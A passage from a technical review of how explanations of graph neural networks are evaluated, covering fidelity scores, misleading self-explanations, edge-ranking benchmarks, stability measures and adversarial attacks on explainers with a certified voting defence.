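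But fine-tuning on these graphs can reveal the label. If an explainer deletes the bonds of every nitro group, mutagenic molecules end up with loose nitrogen and oxygen atoms. The GNN can learn to recognise the loose atoms, so accuracy stays high and a correct explanation looks useless.

F-Fidelity, a later method, reduces this risk by fine-tuning the GNN on inputs that are masked at random, without regard to any explanation. It then limits how much it removes during the test, so the altered graphs resemble those used for fine-tuning.

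Both fine-tuning methods test a slightly different network from the original. Fine-tuning B on smaller graphs could teach it to ignore the edge count, and the score would then fail to reflect the original B's reliance on it.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful on one measure and unfaithful on another.

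### Explanations that score well without explaining

In a self-explaining GNN, an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts the class from it. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selected subgraph can be an unfaithful explanation even though the classifier receives nothing else.

In one task from Azzolin and colleagues, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which don't affect the class. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier only has to read the selected node's colour. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation contains none of the nodes that determined the class. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular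 designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way.

To test the fidelity scores, they trained networks to give such misleading explanations. GSAT, one of the designs, lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on every dataset. The table shows the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each score rejected, based on up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. MNISTsp contains handwritten digits as graphs of image patches, and SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment.

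| Dataset | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ | Robust Fid⁻ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| MNISTsp | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| SST2P | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

Robust Fidelity fails on the coloured nodes because it deletes only edges, which doesn't change how many nodes of each colour there are. EST, the extension sufficiency test that Azzolin and colleagues propose, considers every graph $G'$ between the explanation and the original:

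$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. Suppose a graph has five blue nodes, three red nodes and one violet node, and the explanation is the violet node. Removing three blue nodes leaves the explanation intact but changes the class, so the explanation fails. Trying every such graph would take too long, so EST tests a sample. When EST tested more than 50 graphs per explanation, its rejection rate in the weakest cases rose to about 65%.

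Misleading explanations also appeared without manipulation. SMGNN, another self-explaining design, reached 87% accuracy on MNISTsp while highlighting background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the same dataset, GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations.

An explanation can pass EST without being useful. On SST2P, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations because GSAT returned the entire sentence. EST can also reject a sound explanation if a single unfamiliar graph changes the class. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

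The proof covers only networks that select their own explanations, using an extractor that can hide the label. GNNExplainer explains a GNN that has already been trained and has no such extractor. But in either case, a fidelity score computed by deleting only edges cannot detect a GNN's use of node counts.

### How the methods compare

*Measuring What Matters*, published in July 2026, compared eight explainers without using planted patterns as correct answers. It covered ten tasks, with 100 predictions for each combination of task and dataset, and used two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks.

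Its main accuracy measure, edge pertinence, tests whether an explainer's ranking beats a random one. The test deletes edges in ranked order until the class changes, up to a limit of 100 deletions, and records the model's output after each one. It then does the same for random orders. If the class changes after $K$ deletions, the score against one random order is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big]$$

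where $C(k)$ and $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ are the outputs after $k$ deletions. This is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than the random order. Edge pertinence averages it over at least 30 random orders.

The table gives the results for node classification. Saliency uses plain gradients, Input×Gradient multiplies them by the input, and LRP divides the output among the inputs layer by layer.

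| Explainer | Edge pertinence | Feature pertinence | Edges deleted before the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.87 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer's edge ranking is barely better than a random one, for which the paper gives an expected score of 0.5. Because ties with random orders count as failures, even the best possible ranking can score below 1. In the four-edge example, deleting *a* changes the class immediately, so no ranking can beat one that starts with *a*. That ranking scores only 0.75, because one in four random orders also starts with *a*. Ties can lower every method's score, so they don't explain why integrated gradients did so much better on the same predictions.

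GNNExplainer follows the model's gradients at every step, so the paper can't be right to attribute the gap to a reliance on random perturbations without access to the inside of the model. A likelier reason, suggested by He and colleagues, is that GNNExplainer's mask loses the size of each edge's effect.

The last column shows how many edges are deleted before the class changes. This number is an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, unless the search runs out of edges or reaches 100 deletions first. GNNExplainer comes much closer to integrated gradients on this measure, and the results for both methods vary widely between datasets and models. GNNExplainer also does well on features, so its weakness here is specific to ranking edges.

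The methods ranked differently in Agarwal and colleagues' test on ogbn-arxiv, where GraphLIME did best. Lower scores were better. Integrated gradients scored 0.528, almost the same as random features (0.529), and GNNExplainer scored 0.430, almost the same as random edges (0.431). The results for integrated gradients are hard to compare between the two studies because Agarwal and colleagues tested it on features instead of edges. But GNNExplainer's edges were close to random in both.

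Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask instead whether an explanation helps a model cope with new kinds of data. Their study, from February 2026, has four steps:

1. Train a GNN on one range of graphs, such as light molecules, and explain its predictions.
2. Find the pattern that an explainer highlights most often, and mark every node that matches it.
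3. Train a new GNN with a penalty for responding to unmarked nodes.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary GNN on a different range, such as heavy molecules.

The score is the relative gain in accuracy. If the ordinary GNN gets 70% right and the guided one 73.5%, the explainer scores 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models. In the main results, the known correct explanations improved accuracy in every case, by 0.01% to 10.6%. On MUTAG, most explainers also improved accuracy, but by much less. These gains are somewhat inflated, because for each range they report only the best result among the three others.

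On graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly 0. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to step 2, which often reduced the explanation to a three-node path. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so the method marked every node and had nothing left to penalise.

This score measures whether an explanation identifies a lasting cause of the label in the data. If a GNN relies on a shortcut that fails on new data, an accurate explanation of that GNN would score badly. Fidelity is the better measure for someone who wants to find the shortcut.

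### Explaining the same prediction twice

*Measuring What Matters* also tested stability by explaining the same prediction of the same model repeatedly. It scales each pair of edge-weight vectors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, to length 1 and computes

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\hat s_1 - \hat s_2\big\|$$

GNNExplainer scored a nearly perfect 0.96 in node classification, but the measure compares the edges' weights, not their order. Two masks with unrelated values close to 0.5 (standard deviation 0.03) would also score 0.96, although their top edges would agree only by chance. Two unrelated masks with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still score about 0.65.

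The high score therefore doesn't contradict Di Mauro and colleagues' finding that restarting GNNExplainer gave weakly related rankings. Users who look only at the top few edges need a test that compares those edges.

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained three types of GNN to distinguish two kinds of random graph: Erdős–Rényi graphs, where edges are placed at random, and Barabási–Albert graphs, where new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Each node had four features: its number of neighbours (degree), its neighbours' average degree, how often its neighbours link to one another, and its core number, which measures how deep it lies in a densely connected part of the graph.

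Every GNN classified all the graphs correctly, but GNNExplainer's feature weights changed with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the embedding size and the random seed. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, but other features often had equal or higher weights.

This study measured something quite different from the 0.96, because it looked at features instead of edges and retrained the GNN with each new seed. Two equally accurate GNNs may use different features, in which case their explanations should differ. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that the variation could come from the GNN, GNNExplainer or both. Explaining one trained GNN with several seeds would separate the two causes.

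The mismatch with theory is also weak evidence that the explanation is wrong. The study's Barabási–Albert graphs were built with about three edges per new node, which gives almost every node a core number of exactly 3. Erdős–Rényi graphs of the same size typically contain several core numbers. A GNN could therefore tell the graphs apart by core number, and an explainer that reported this would be right. The study does establish that one trained model's feature weights can't support general claims about how GNNs distinguish these graphs.

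### Small changes to the graph

Another kind of stability concerns the input. If a small change to a graph leaves the prediction the same, users may expect the explanation to stay similar too. Agarwal and colleagues derived upper limits on how much three kinds of explanation can change. For plain gradients, the limit is

$$\big\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\big\| \leq \gamma\,\big\|x' - x\big\|$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are a node's features before and after the change, and $\gamma$ depends on the network's weights and on how much the prediction moves. For GraphMask, the change in a gate is at most a constant times the change in the embeddings that the gate network reads. The limit for GraphLIME depends on its similarity matrices. They give no stability limit for GNNExplainer, whose mask comes from a new optimisation with a random start.

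The limit for gradients needs a stronger assumption than the one in the paper, which only requires that the activation function itself can't change too quickly. The common function $\max(0, x)$ meets this condition, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, so two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close and still have different gradients.

In the instability test on ogbn-arxiv with small random changes, where lower is more stable, GNNExplainer scored 0.376 and random edges scored 0.378. Two unrelated selections that each contain 25% of the edges would differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 of the edges, so GNNExplainer's selections before and after the change overlapped no more than expected by chance. GraphMask was much more stable, at 0.125, but its explanations were the least faithful of the nine methods on that dataset. Stability alone doesn't make an explainer useful,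 because one that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable.

Deliberate changes to a graph can disrupt an explanation more than random ones. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) searched for the edge additions and deletions that would disrupt the explanation most. They required the GNN's prediction to stay correct, the original explanation's edges to remain in the graph and the graph's overall structure to look similar. The table shows the percentage of the original edges that dropped out of the explanation after two such changes, with random changes for comparison.

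| Explainer and dataset | Random changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, MUTAG | 35 | 65 |
| GNNExplainer, Reddit discussions | 33 | 48 |
| PGExplainer, tree with cycles | 5 | 48 |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 26 | 70 |

The high figures for GNNExplainer after random changes may come partly from its random start. Running it again on the unchanged graph would show how much the random start contributes, but Li and colleagues don't report this comparison. The evidence for PGExplainer is clearer, since random changes hardly affected it on the tree dataset.

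Li, Geisler and colleagues designed a similar attack on PGExplainer and measured the overlap between each explanation and the planted pattern. On one dataset, changing an average of 5.6 edges reduced the overlap from 0.64 to 0.38, while the predicted class changed for only 0.2% of nodes. The same altered graphs reduced GNNExplainer's overlap from 0.71 to 0.40, although the attack had targeted only PGExplainer. Fifteen random changes had almost no effect on PGExplainer, but in a graph of about 300 nodes, most were probably far from the target.

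However, an explanation can change without getting worse. Suppose the four-edge node starts with only edge *b*, which fully accounts for its positive class. Adding *a* keeps the class positive and leaves *b* in place, but *a* is now the stronger evidence. An accurate explainer limited to one edge would switch from *b* to *a*, and Li, Pang and colleagues' measure would count this as a complete change.

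In the attack on PGExplainer, the probability of the original class moved by 0.14 on average, so the basis for the GNN's prediction may have changed too. The drop in overlap with the planted pattern is still a concern if the GNN kept using that pattern. Testing the fidelity of the old and new explanations on the altered graph would help show which is wrong.

Li, Pang and colleagues tried two defences, neither of which worked well. Comparing the structure of altered and original graphs didn't reliably reveal the changes, because the two were more than 95% similar. Hiding the explainer's loss function weakened the attack but didn't stop it. They left developing explainers with a mathematical guarantee to future work.

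The same team later developed a certified method, XGNNCert. It divides the information about a graph's edges among many smaller graphs, so that one changed edge affects only a limited number of them. It explains each smaller graph separately and selects the edges that get the most votes across these explanations. Suppose an edge in the final explanation has 12 votes, the highest-ranked edge outside it has 7, and each change to the original graph affects the votes from only one smaller graph. Each change can narrow the gap by at most two votes, so two changes cannot reverse the order.

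This guarantee covers the combined vote, not GNNExplainer or PGExplainer run in the usual way. It limits only how much the explanation can change, so a wrong explanation can also be certified.
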